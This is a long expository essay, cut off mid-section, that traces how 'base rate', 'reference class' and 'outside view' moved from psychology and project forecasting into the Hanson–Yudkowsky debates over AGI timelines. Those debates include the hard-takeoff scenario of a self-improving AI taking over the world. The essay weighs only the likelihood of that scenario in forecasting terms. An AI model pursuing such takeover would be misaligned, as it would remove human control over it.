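# "Base rate", "reference class" and "outside view": how the terms reached AI forecasting and what they mean there

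## 1973 to 2004: what psychologists meant by base rate, reference class and outside view

A base rate is the proportion of cases in a stated group that have a given outcome. If 15 of every 100 taxis in a city are green, the base rate of green taxis there is 15%. The group, here the city's taxis, is called the reference class. Psychologists say forecasters take an outside view when they start from base rates and predict a case from the outcomes of similar past cases. An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case itself, such as its plan, causes or mechanism.

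These terms come from statistics, philosophy and the psychology of judgment. From the mid-2000s people began to use them in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and about whether such a system would cause a catastrophe. The terms have three senses in those arguments. In the statistical sense, a base rate is only a measured frequency. The psychological sense adds psychologists' claim that people give such frequencies too little weight and would forecast better if they started from them. In the argumentative sense, a speaker cites a base rate to show that the other side has the burden of proof. The psychological sense gave the terms most of their later prestige, and it goes back to work that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began publishing at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in the early 1970s.

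### Base rates and priors

A prior is the probability someone holds before considering a given piece of evidence. It may come from a base rate, a theory or a hunch. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how much the evidence should change it. The usual teaching example is the taxicab problem, which Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, took from Kahneman and Tversky. In one city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab causes an accident at night and drives off, and a witness says it was Green. When the court tests the witness under similar conditions, he names either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

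The calculation is shortest in odds. The prior odds of Green against Blue are 15 to 85. The witness says "Green" for 80% of Green cabs and for 20% of Blue ones, so his word multiplies those odds by 80/20, a factor known as the likelihood ratio:

(15/85) × (80/20) = 12/17

Odds of 12 to 17 are a probability of 12/29, or about 41%. Counting cabs gives the same answer. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Green ones green and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 Blue ones green. Most of his "Green" reports would therefore be wrong, even though he is right four times out of five.

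Few people give the correct answer, 41%. Bar-Hillel reported that across three studies with 147 subjects, the median and the most common answer were both 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the base rate. Changing the order of the information or the majority colour made no difference. She proposed that people leave out the base rate because they think it is irrelevant to the case. In an earlier study by Lyon and Slovic, half the subjects endorsed the statement that only the witness mattered, even though the correct argument was also an option.

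That reaction is more reasonable than it looks, because the 15% describes the city's whole fleet, while the calculation requires the share of Green cabs among cabs that might have had this accident, at night and in that part of town. If the Green company runs mostly night shifts, the two figures differ. To solve the puzzle, readers have to assume they are the same.

### Which class?

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data alone don't determine which to use. John Venn, the English logician, illustrated it in 1876 with John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, and the chance that he will live to sixty-one. Records for Englishmen of fifty and records for consumptives give different figures, and both can be accurate. Looking up consumptive Englishmen of fifty would combine the two classes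 but still leave out Smith's occupation, diet and family history. Each added detail makes the class more like him but leaves fewer people in it, until he is the only member and there is no record to consult.

Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, named the reference class problem in 1949. In practice, he advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but this leaves open what to do when two equally narrow classes give different probabilities. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that treating probability as a degree of belief does not avoid the problem, since a believer must still decide which facts about Smith to take into account, and different selections give different probabilities.

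### Engineers and lawyers

An experiment in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) made base rates a subject for psychologists. They proposed that people judge how likely an outcome is by how closely it resembles the evidence, a shortcut they named representativeness. Resemblance does not depend on how common the outcome is, so if people rely on it, changing the base rate should barely change their answers.

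Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and that the five descriptions on the form were chosen at random from those 100. Another 86 people read the same text, but with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups estimated the probability that each man described was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who has no interest in politics and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

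Nobody knows the likelihood ratio for Jack, that is, how much better his description fits an engineer than a lawyer. But the ratio is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one divides the second group's odds by the first's, leaving (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44. Bayes' rule therefore requires the odds that Jack is an engineer to be 5.44 times as high in the second group as in the first, however well the description fits an engineer. A description judged 50% likely to be of an engineer when there are 30 engineers should be judged about 84% likely when there are 70.

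The average answers were 50% and 55%. With no description, subjects gave 30% and 70%, which were correct. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote a description that was meant to carry no information about the person's profession. It described Dick, a married man of 30 who was able, motivated and well liked. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups. People evidently knew how to use the base rate but stopped using it when they were given a description, even an uninformative one.

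Fifteen years later Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, pointed to a premise that the subjects had to take on trust. The proportion of engineers among the hundred matters only if someone really drew the descriptions at random, and in 1973 the experimenters had merely said so, having in fact composed the descriptions to fit or not to fit a stereotype. In the new version, with 97 students at the University of Constance, about half read the old cover story. The others saw ten sheets marked E or L in the right proportion, watched the experimenter fold them and drop them into an urn, and drew one themselves. (Every sheet in an urn bore the same description, which no one noticed.)

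The two base-rate groups' answers differed by an average of 9.8 percentage points when the students were only told about the random draw, and by 17.3 when they could see it. For Dick, the gap rose from 1.2 points to 17.8. Use of the base rate rose from .35 to .63 on an index where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following Bayes' rule. In a second experiment, the students judged whether a football team had won a game, given its season record and the half-time score. Gigerenzer and colleagues could not distinguish the students' answers from Bayesian ones.

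The effect is therefore real, since even subjects who drew from the urn fell short of Bayes' rule, but it is not a fixed trait of the mind. Gigerenzer and colleagues also separated two terms that others had treated as the same: "base-rate neglect", which describes what people do, and "base-rate fallacy", which adds that they were wrong to do it and so needs a separate argument. In their example, someone meets a fifty-year-old man at the dean's birthday party and tries to guess his profession. The national distribution of professions would be a poor place to start, because nobody picked him at random from the nation.

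Koehler (1996) reviewed the literature in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they have learned them from experience or when the figures are reliable. He also objected to judging people wrong by applying Bayes' rule mechanically, without checking its assumptions. He argued that base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. The philosopher Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, thought even this too loose, because Koehler did not distinguish the claim that a known base rate permits someone to adopt it as a probability from the claim that it requires them to. Someone who declines to start from a given base rate has made a mistake only if the second claim is true.

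### The 1977 report

The advice to start from the class comes from *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a technical report for the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Kahneman and Tversky wanted to help experts forecast quantities such as sales, costs or completion dates. They divided what such an expert knows into singular information, which is evidence about the particular case, and distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. They also called distributional information base-rate data. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional.

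They added that distributional data is not the same as a Bayesian prior. Data is distributional because of its content, while a prior is whatever someone believed before the next piece of information came in, and it need not rest on a count of past cases. Suppose an editor reads a manuscript, forms a view of its prospects and only then looks up how novels sell. Her prior came from singular information, and the base rate was new evidence.

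In the report, Kahneman and Tversky use the same division to explain why plans run late. In the "internal approach", a planner looks at the parts of the project and at what might delay each of them. Each mishap is unlikely, so the plan seems sound, but a building is finished on time only if nothing goes wrong. With ten independent hazards of 5% each, the chance of at least one is about 40%, and people are bad at judging such combined risks by intuition. In the "external approach", the planner asks how long projects of this kind usually take, without trying to work out how this one might fail. Kahneman and Tversky called the underestimates that come from the internal approach the "planning fallacy", and noted that they persist even when underestimating carries a penalty.

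Their correction has five steps, which they worked through for a publisher predicting the sales of a book.

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known or can be estimated. Several will usually suggest themselves: books by the same author, books on the same topic, hardcover novels in general. The broadest class has the best statistics but may be too mixed to compare with this book. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be too few of them to cover what could happen. In this example the authors leaned towards books on the same topic.
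2. Find or estimate the distribution of outcomes in the class. Here the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Let the expert make an intuitive estimate from the singular information: 12,000 copies.
4. Judge how predictable such outcomes are, as a correlation between predictions and results. If there are no records, ask how often the expert could tell which of two manuscripts will sell better. A share p of correct answers gives a rough correlation of 2p − 1, so 80% gives 0.6.
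5. Move the estimate towards the class average in proportion.

The last step comes to

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The forecast would be the class average if the correlation were zero, and the expert's own figure if it were perfect. Between those extremes, the forecast combines the two, giving the expert's judgment more weight the better its track record. Kahneman and Tversky applied the same reasoning to the range of uncertainty. Under standard assumptions, a correlation of 0.4 justifies a confidence interval only 8% narrower than the interval for the whole class, which many of their students found hard to believe.

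They anticipated the objection that such forecasts stay near the average and will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of titles, because the errors average out. It is weaker when there is a single case and missing the exception would do far more harm than a false alarm.

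According to the report, many prediction problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant distributional information. For problems such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, the expert "must rely exclusively on singular information". A few pages later, the report describes how to find distributional information for some hard cases. The costs of development projects in different technologies can't sensibly be compared, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets can, because these depend on how realistic the planners are. Likewise, nobody in 1977 had data on England's share of the world market for personal urban transport systems in 2000. One could instead estimate how England's shares would be distributed over many advanced technologies in that year, using the distribution at the time and the trend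 in England's trade, and then place transport within that distribution.

A forecaster can therefore sometimes create a reference class by changing the question. The drawback in the English example is that the "distribution" is itself a forecast, based on a judgment about a trend. Kahneman and Tversky also offered no test for telling an essentially unique problem from one that could be recast. A forecaster could surely have grouped leukaemia with other diseases for which researchers had sought a cure.

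Their experience suggested that the scheme was feasible, but they noted that its procedures had "not been subjected to systematic evaluation" and asked readers to treat them as suggestions for better practice.

### The curriculum project

Sixteen years later, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) replaced "internal approach" and "external approach" with "inside view" and "outside view" in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, published in a management journal. They argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect "the statistics of the past". Forecasts are too optimistic because the inside view bases them on plans and scenarios.

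The paper also contains the story that most later writers use to explain the distinction, which the forum post *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reproduces. In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team on a curriculum in judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to have a complete draft ready for the Ministry of Education. The estimates ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

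The expert had known both things all along, but he used the second only when someone asked him the other question. The story is weak evidence that the outside view forecasts well, because it is one case and the class consisted of whatever teams one man could remember. Kahneman agreed, calling the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke" in a passage from his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that McKinsey Quarterly excerpted. He defended the method on general grounds, provided that the forecaster has chosen the class properly. That choice was easy in the story, because everyone present accepted other curriculum teams as the comparison and no other class was considered.

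The retellings also simplified the method. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, described the outside view in the curriculum case as completely ignoring the details of the project. In the 1977 formula, that means setting the correlation to zero, which gives the expert's own estimate no weight. Kahneman and Tversky had recommended this only where judgment has no predictive value.

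### The Edinburgh tram

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the idea into an administrative procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project in it. In 2003 the British Treasury warned in its guidance that people who appraise public projects are systematically too optimistic, and the Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to measure by how much. They collected the cost overruns of 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels, and converted them into "uplifts", percentages to add to a new project's budget. For a rail project, the uplift was 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance.

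The first recorded use came in October 2004, as Flyvbjerg relates. The engineering firm Ove Arup was reviewing the business case for Line 2 of a planned Edinburgh tram on behalf of a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter put the base cost at £255 million and had added 25% for contingencies and optimism, about £320 million in all. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the same base:

| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Total |
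|---|---|---|
| Promoter's business case | £255m + £64m | about £320m |
| 50% chance of staying within budget | £255m × 1.40 | £357m |
| 80% chance of staying within budget | £255m × 1.57 | £400m |

Arup thought even the larger figures were probably low, since the uplifts apply to projects at the point of decision and Line 2 had not reached that point. The £255 million was the promoter's own estimate, an inside view, and the reference class supplied only the multiplier. This put the 1977 recasting into practice, with overruns in place of costs, and it gave the project's details a larger role than the talk of ignoring them implies.

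According to Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, the forecast led to a re-evaluation of the tram. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, told the official inquiry that the line Edinburgh eventually built cost 52% more than its budget in real terms. That overrun falls between the two rail uplifts, which is encouraging, but the scheme and its budget had changed since Arup's review, and one project cannot confirm a distribution. Flyvbjerg also developed the method, so he is hardly a neutral judge of it. In 2006 he wrote that experiments had shown it to be more accurate than conventional forecasting, but in the one he described, students rated their own academic prospects less optimistically after a question about their own and their classmates' entrance scores. The students did not choose a reference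 class or place a case in a distribution.

In the inquiry report, Flyvbjerg and Budzier warned that the inside view can return at the final step, when planners may adjust the class figure if their project is more or less risky than the others. Unless they have objective evidence for the adjustment, their optimism returns with it. In the tram's 2005 business case, the team put its chance of staying within the funding at more than 95%, when data it already had suggested 80%. Planners may also be tempted to drop outliers from the class. In a later set of 63 light rail projects, 6% had overruns of 143% or more. Flyvbjerg and Budzier insisted that such outliers belong in the reference class, because they usually come from several ordinary problems happening at once and not from freak events.

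Railways suit this method unusually well because dozens have been finished, the outcome is a single number, and hardly anyone disputes that a tram line should be compared with other tram lines. Flyvbjerg expected the method to help most with projects that are new to their planners but use familiar technology. He wrote that for new technologies, the right reference class is harder to choose and a forecast based on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes.

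## 2005 to 2013: the terms enter arguments about artificial general intelligence

An early attempt to apply the outside view to AI appeared in October 2005 on extropy-chat, the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, whose members hoped that technology would radically extend human life and abilities. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson (2005), quoted a passage from a book review by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The passage cited Kahneman and Lovallo's opinion that the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" when people use both methods with equal skill. Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of looking at how long similar innovations took.

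The terms were not new to the list. Max More (2005), the institute's chairman, replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* with a commentary from 2004 that recommended "reference-class forecasting" to business managers. But Hanson was asking about a different kind of forecast. Kahneman's planners were making predictions about their own work, and the evidence that planners are too optimistic comes from such predictions. People who forecast the arrival of AI are often not building it, so studies of late textbooks can't show whether their forecasts tend to be too early or too late.

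### The class of unprecedented events

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected to using an outside view to forecast when AI would arrive. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that an outside view needs data that is close to independent and identically distributed, like flips of one coin, where the same process produces every flip and no flip affects another. He argued that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI, so "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive." In his view, people used analogies instead, and tended to choose them after deciding on the answer. He did not claim that anyone could predict the date from an inside view either.

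Hanson replied that the psychologists had set no such condition, and he proposed a reference class made up of all the events that someone had predicted while saying that nothing like them had ever happened. The claim that a predicted event was unique would therefore put it in the class. He argued that counting how many of these events came about, and how long they took, would give a useful estimate even if one knew nothing else about the event in question. A regression could then take account of other features of the predictions.

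Yudkowsky thought Hanson had made up this class with a fair idea of what the data would show, and could just as well have chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a list of the cases, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what counted, and would more easily remember the successes or the failures depending on which they hoped to find. He reserved the term "outside view" for situations like that of Kahneman's curriculum team, in which people can look up, or ask an expert, what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing."

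Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that one can do statistics on any dataset, and that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement because the inside view is often bad. He compared the crude outside view to simple linear models, which often beat expert intuition. The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because researchers had checked those models against many known outcomes, and Hanson gave no count for the class he proposed.

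Yudkowsky could have cited the 1977 report's advice on "essentially unique" problems, and Hanson could have cited its recasting of the question about urban transport. The 1993 paper they were arguing about does not settle the dispute either. Kahneman and Lovallo required the cases in a class to be "similar in relevant respects", but they also complained that people reject the outside view as "crude analogy from superficially similar instances". They gave no test for telling a relevant similarity from a superficial one.

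### Growth modes

The argument continued on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky shared. In *Beware the Inside View*, Hanson (2007) described doing a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle and becoming sure, several times, that many pieces were missing or came from another box. He overruled the impression because it seemed unlikely that so many pieces would be wrong, and in the end one piece was missing and none was extra. He suggested that most ways of overcoming bias are like this, and ended by asking which outside views are valid.

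A year later he offered one for AI. In *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008), he used "singularity" for a sudden, lasting jump in the rate of growth, and counted perhaps four so far: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, later set out the doubling times behind the argument. Dividing each by the next gives the speed-up:

| Growth mode | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up on the mode before |
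|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters | Population | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farming | Population and economy | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | Economy | 15 years | 57 times |

If the next jump is also by a factor of 150 to 300, a doubling time of 15 years shrinks to between 18 and 37 days. Hanson's post gave a week to a month, which Yudkowsky restated as one to two weeks. *Phase Shifts*, a blog post about Hanson's argument, explains the shorter figure. Hanson thought the industrial speed-up was unfinished and would settle at a doubling about every six years. Dividing six years by the same factors gives 7 to 15 days.

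The six-year figure also changes the last speed-up in the table from 57 to 143, which brings it into line with the others. But Hanson had inferred the six years from the historical series itself, so the fit of one of the three ratios is partly circular. The table also switches from brain size to population to economic output. A forecaster with four cases can't do much about either problem. Hanson kept his claims about timing loose, saying that the world was perhaps overdue for another transition and would be substantially overdue in a century.

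Hanson's conclusion about who would gain mattered most to Yudkowsky, who expected an AI that could improve its own design to do so repeatedly, perhaps so fast that a single machine could take over the world. This became known as a hard takeoff, or "foom". Hanson argued that early adopters had gained less of an advantage with each transition, and gave three possible reasons. Fewer generations now pass in one doubling time, people can copy an innovation without being displaced by its inventors, and economies depend on one another over larger areas, so that when Britain industrialised it did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". This part of his forecast is an inside view, because it depends on a judgement about whether these mechanisms would still operate when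 the newcomer is a machine.

### Causes and surfaces

Yudkowsky replied at once with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008), in which Plato argues that souls must survive death because death is like sleep and waking follows sleep. When his opponent Phaecrinon points out that death and sleep are different, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, like a software manager who insists that his project is special. Phaecrinon asks why life should not resemble a candle, which burns out and does not relight.

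Phaecrinon argues that the outside view and the inside view suit different problems. The outside view works for writing textbooks and Christmas shopping, which people have done many times under much the same conditions. The inside view works for engineers deciding which of many possible designs will land on the Moon, because they understand the parts precisely. Both methods may fail when a process is new and nobody understands it well. Even then, he says, people who disagree about mechanisms can argue about something testable, while people with rival reference classes can only call each other fools. Yudkowsky gives the last word to Plato, who makes the good point that those who argue about mechanisms may only be "coming to agreement on folly", and that either of the rival reference classes might have predicted better.

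Hanson (2008), in *Parsing the Parable*, objected that he had never claimed his outside view was the only one, the best one, or one that overruled inside views. He thought inside and outside views were usually about equally valuable. He agreed that uncertainty makes it harder to choose a reference class, but it also makes it harder to choose which factors to include in a model of the mechanism, so he saw no general rule favouring the inside view when little is known. He had not yet seen a detailed inside analysis of the inequality question, only people noting that nobody could rule out a huge inequality.

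Yudkowsky described his alternative that November in *The Weak Inside View*. Someone taking the "weak inside view" reasons about causes but draws only rough, qualitative conclusions. Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power. He would not bet against someone who extended the graph from 2008 to 2015. But on his argument, a trend is a poor guide once its cause has changed. Human engineers thinking at a constant speed had produced all the data. If minds running a million times faster did the engineering, progress ought to speed up, although he could not say by how much.

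He asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue, and Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. In *Setting the Stage*, posted the same month, Hanson gave less than 1% to a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. If such a takeover would break the series, these estimates imply that Hanson thought the chance of a takeover was no more than 2% to 4% even if the series did break. Most of his confidence that a takeover would not happen therefore had to come from something other than the series. The other grounds he named were the slow progress of hand-coded AI, the opinions of older AI researchers, and above all the concepts that economists use to study growth.

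### Reference class tennis

By 2010 the discussion had moved to LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts. A pseudonymous member, taw (2009), had already brought up the method there in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, and in January 2010 taw applied it to the forum's own beliefs. Taw argued that belief in a singularity belongs in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. According to taw, that class is huge and has a success rate of 0%, so the probability of a singularity must be very low. Taw invited anyone who disagreed to find a convincing class that gave a singularity better odds.

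Yudkowsky answered in February by setting taw's class beside Hanson's and adding one of his own, to show how easy it was.

| | Past cases | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Prophecies of a new world | Nothing of the kind will happen |
| Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up, doubling in weeks |
| Yudkowsky | The first life; the first human design, as opposed to evolution | Anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious |

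Each case in Yudkowsky's class involves a change in the process of optimization, the search for better designs. There was no such search before life. Natural selection began one, and later people could design things deliberately. An AI that redesigns itself would be the next such change.

He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's class with one of its own, and there is no rule for deciding between them. Hindsight does not help much, because people will choose a precedent that fits whatever happened. They will compare a local takeoff to the origin of life, a general acceleration to the start of farming, and a future in which nothing happens to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel. This is the old reference class problem, except that the people choosing the class now have a stake in the choice, whereas John Smith's doctor had none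 in whether to class him as an Englishman or a consumptive.

The three classes are not equally good. taw's is by far the largest, but it is a class of beliefs, and most people who held them were not thinking about technology. The 0% also depends on what one counts. People who expected much longer lives, or a society that their grandparents would not have recognised, have sometimes been right. Commenters also pointed out that the belief that the future will be just like the past has an equally poor record. Hanson's class consists of events with measurable rates and yields a number that could turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky's has two members and supports only a warning against caution. He offered it to make a point about the game, and said that he would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

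### When may one stop?

The word "halter" in Yudkowsky's title refers to a further complaint, about how people use a reference class once they have chosen it. Someone who says "Outside view!" may be offering an estimate, or may be telling the other side that further argument about the particular case is itself a symptom of bias. The second use, the term's argumentative sense, puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the case is different and can make their reasons look like excuses before anyone has heard them. Hanson's 2008 post had come close to this use. He wrote that people like inside views because they "show off" inside knowledge, and told readers to "expect to hear excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception, though he also recommended an open mind.

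Yudkowsky granted that such a halt is sometimes right, and gave homework as an example. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it, which was also when they said they usually finished. He then imagined a new student who had planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, had finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early, and now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. The sensible forecast is that she will finish 1 day early, and if she starts to explain why this time is different, the sensible reply is to offer her a bet.

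Several things justify cutting her off. There are many earlier cases, and they differ from one another as much as they differ from the new one. The same causes seem to operate each time. There is also direct evidence that using her reasons will make the forecast worse, because people who picture their plans in detail become more optimistic but don't finish any sooner. Under the 1977 procedure, her predictions deserve almost no weight because they barely correlate with results.

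Hanson's reference class for self-improving AI consisted of four growth modes, separated by millions of years at one end of the series and a few thousand at the other. Yudkowsky found Hanson's extrapolation from them interesting but did not accept it. He objected to the further claim that adjusting the estimate in light of other arguments would probably make it worse. The evidence for that claim still came from the homework studies. Nobody had a record of past growth transitions in which people who reasoned about mechanisms had done worse than people who extrapolated, so nobody could say how much weight such reasoning deserved. Yudkowsky was right on this point, so the case-specific arguments should be considered, though they may turn out to be weak.

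Some defenders of the outside view went further than Hanson. *In defense of the outside view* (cousin_it, 2010) called it an "argument from typicality" and held that even a superficial similarity carries some information and is harder to fake than a long chain of reasoning. For example, AGI is a research project, and research projects run late. One critic had joked that by this logic Barack Obama could not be President, because people don't become President. cousin_it replied that this would be a reasonable conclusion about a man about whom nothing else was known, and agreed that particulars could overturn it if they showed how a case differed from typical ones. Another commenter pointed out that a record of late projects counts against any predicted date for AGI, but not against AGI being possible.

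### Hanson's replies

Hanson replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that it was unfair to describe him as wanting to end the discussion because of one projection. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually did not do this, but maintained that he had done so in the 2008 post. Hanson also replaced the sharp division between the two views with a continuum. At one end were abstractions based on surface features of widely known value, and at the other were abstractions about internal workings that need longer chains of inference. He argued that warning people that a kind of argument tends to be weak does not forbid anyone from making it. He proposed asking what each abstraction, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", leaves out and how useful it has been to the people who used it before.

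In the same thread, Hanson thought the obvious outside view of a first meeting with aliens was the record of earlier contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why one should not use the same history to plot how contacts had grown more peaceful as technology advanced, and extend the trend to predict extremely peaceful aliens. He suspected that in such cases people search for a reference class that supports what they already believe, then call the result the "outside view", which hides the search.

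Three years later, Hanson (2013) answered in *Foom Debate, Again* that the transitions to humans, farming and industry gave "a useful if weak data-driven prior", not one true analogy or a law of history. Under this prior, sudden, lasting jumps in growth are very rare, their gains have spread more and more equally, and they seem to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. He argued that dozens of new factors had affected growth over the same few million years without causing a jump, so an AI's ability to alter its own design was not enough to make one likely. When choosing a reference class, he preferred categories that a community of researchers had already found useful on related problems. For a jump in the world's overall capacity, he therefore used the economics of growth.

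This addresses the charge of reference class tennis by providing a way to choose a class that does not depend on who is choosing, but it has two weaknesses. Economists developed their categories by studying economies in which people did the thinking, so Yudkowsky's point about changed causes applies to the categories as much as to the trends. Specialists may also disagree about the cases. A later LessWrong post, *Phase transitions and AGI*, contrasts Hanson's separate modes with a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which fits a single accelerating curve to all the long-run data. If Kremer's curve is the better description, there were no separate jumps to count. His model also gives a reason to expect faster growth if AI can substitute for labour.

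Hanson continued to take outside views of AI, using other reference classes. AI Impacts, a research group, later recorded his opinion that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the AI boom then under way looked no different from earlier ones, though it did not fade as they had.

### "An" outside view

In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's renamed institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that forecasters use several reference classes, weighting each by how relevant it seems, instead of looking for the one right class. Statisticians call this model combination. He compared it to choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, where one might consider online reviews, a friend's advice and one's own usual taste in food.

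A made-up example shows how weighting several reference classes can narrow a dispute over which one to use, known as "reference class tennis". Suppose that three classes give an event probabilities of 1%, 10% and 60%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 24%. Someone who weights them 70%, 20% and 10% gets 9%, and someone who reverses those weights gets 44%. Their estimates differ by a factor of five, while the probabilities from their favourite classes differ by a factor of sixty, and each can see which weight the other would have to change.

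The weights are still a matter of judgment. One reader asked whether combining many outside views amounts to taking an inside view. Another answered that it does, and that picking a single favourite does too. A third suggested fixing the list of classes before framing the question. That would address the objection Yudkowsky raised in 2005, but only if people fix the list before they know what they want to ask.

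Muehlhauser also recommended that people stop saying "the outside view" and instead say "an outside view" or "some outside views". A mathematician among his readers liked this, because people in his field say "an algebraic closure", never "the algebraic closure", which reminds them that somebody had to choose it.

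## 2011 to 2021: superforecasting, effective altruism and a wider "outside view"

While LessWrong's members debated which outside views to use, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, whom Hanson had quoted in 2005, were testing the method on world politics. Their Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Five university teams estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date.

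*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019), a review for AI Impacts, summarizes the project's results. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, and its combined forecasts beat a control group's by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Each year Tetlock and Mellers named the best 2% of their volunteers "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. About 70% kept that rank the following year, so most of their success wasn't luck.

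### Outside first

Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* (2015) made the base rate the first step in a routine. In one of its examples, which the economist Bryan Caplan quoted in Econlib's *Outside First* (2015), the task is to judge whether the Renzetti family owns a pet. In the Actuarial Review's retelling, Frank Renzetti is a bookkeeper who lives in a small house with his wife Mary and their four-year-old son Tommy. A superforecaster first looks up the share of American households that own a pet, which is 62%, and then uses the details about the family to move that figure up or down, whereas most people start from the details.

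A likelihood ratio determines how far to move the initial 62% estimate, as in the taxicab problem. Suppose that families with a young child are 1.5 times as common among pet owners as among other households (an invented figure). The odds of owning a pet become (62/38) × 1.5, or about 2.45 to 1, and the probability rises from 62% to 71%.

The same method can be applied to politics, though with less data. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by Scott Alexander, illustrates it with the chance of another Korean war. He reasoned that the two Koreas had last fought about 50 years earlier, so the probability of a war in any decade should be no more than about 20%. The reference class for that estimate is about five decades of Korean history. North Korea also has fewer allies than it used to, which might lower the figure to 15%.

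Kahneman and Tversky had tied the size of the adjustment to the expert's track record. Superforecasters mostly set it by feel, but they could learn from their tournament scores. A participant who commented under Caplan's post recalled easy gains on questions about whether a war would start within a few months. Other people often put the probability at 10% to 20%, while he bet at 1% to 3%. He also said he had done well on China because he knew how its officials regarded Facebook, which is an inside view.

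### An hour of training

The best evidence that people can learn the routine comes from an experiment within the project. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to training that took less than an hour. The training covered comparison classes (their term for reference classes), averaging several estimates, updating on new evidence and avoiding common biases. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, so a perfect score is zero. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5, and someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32.

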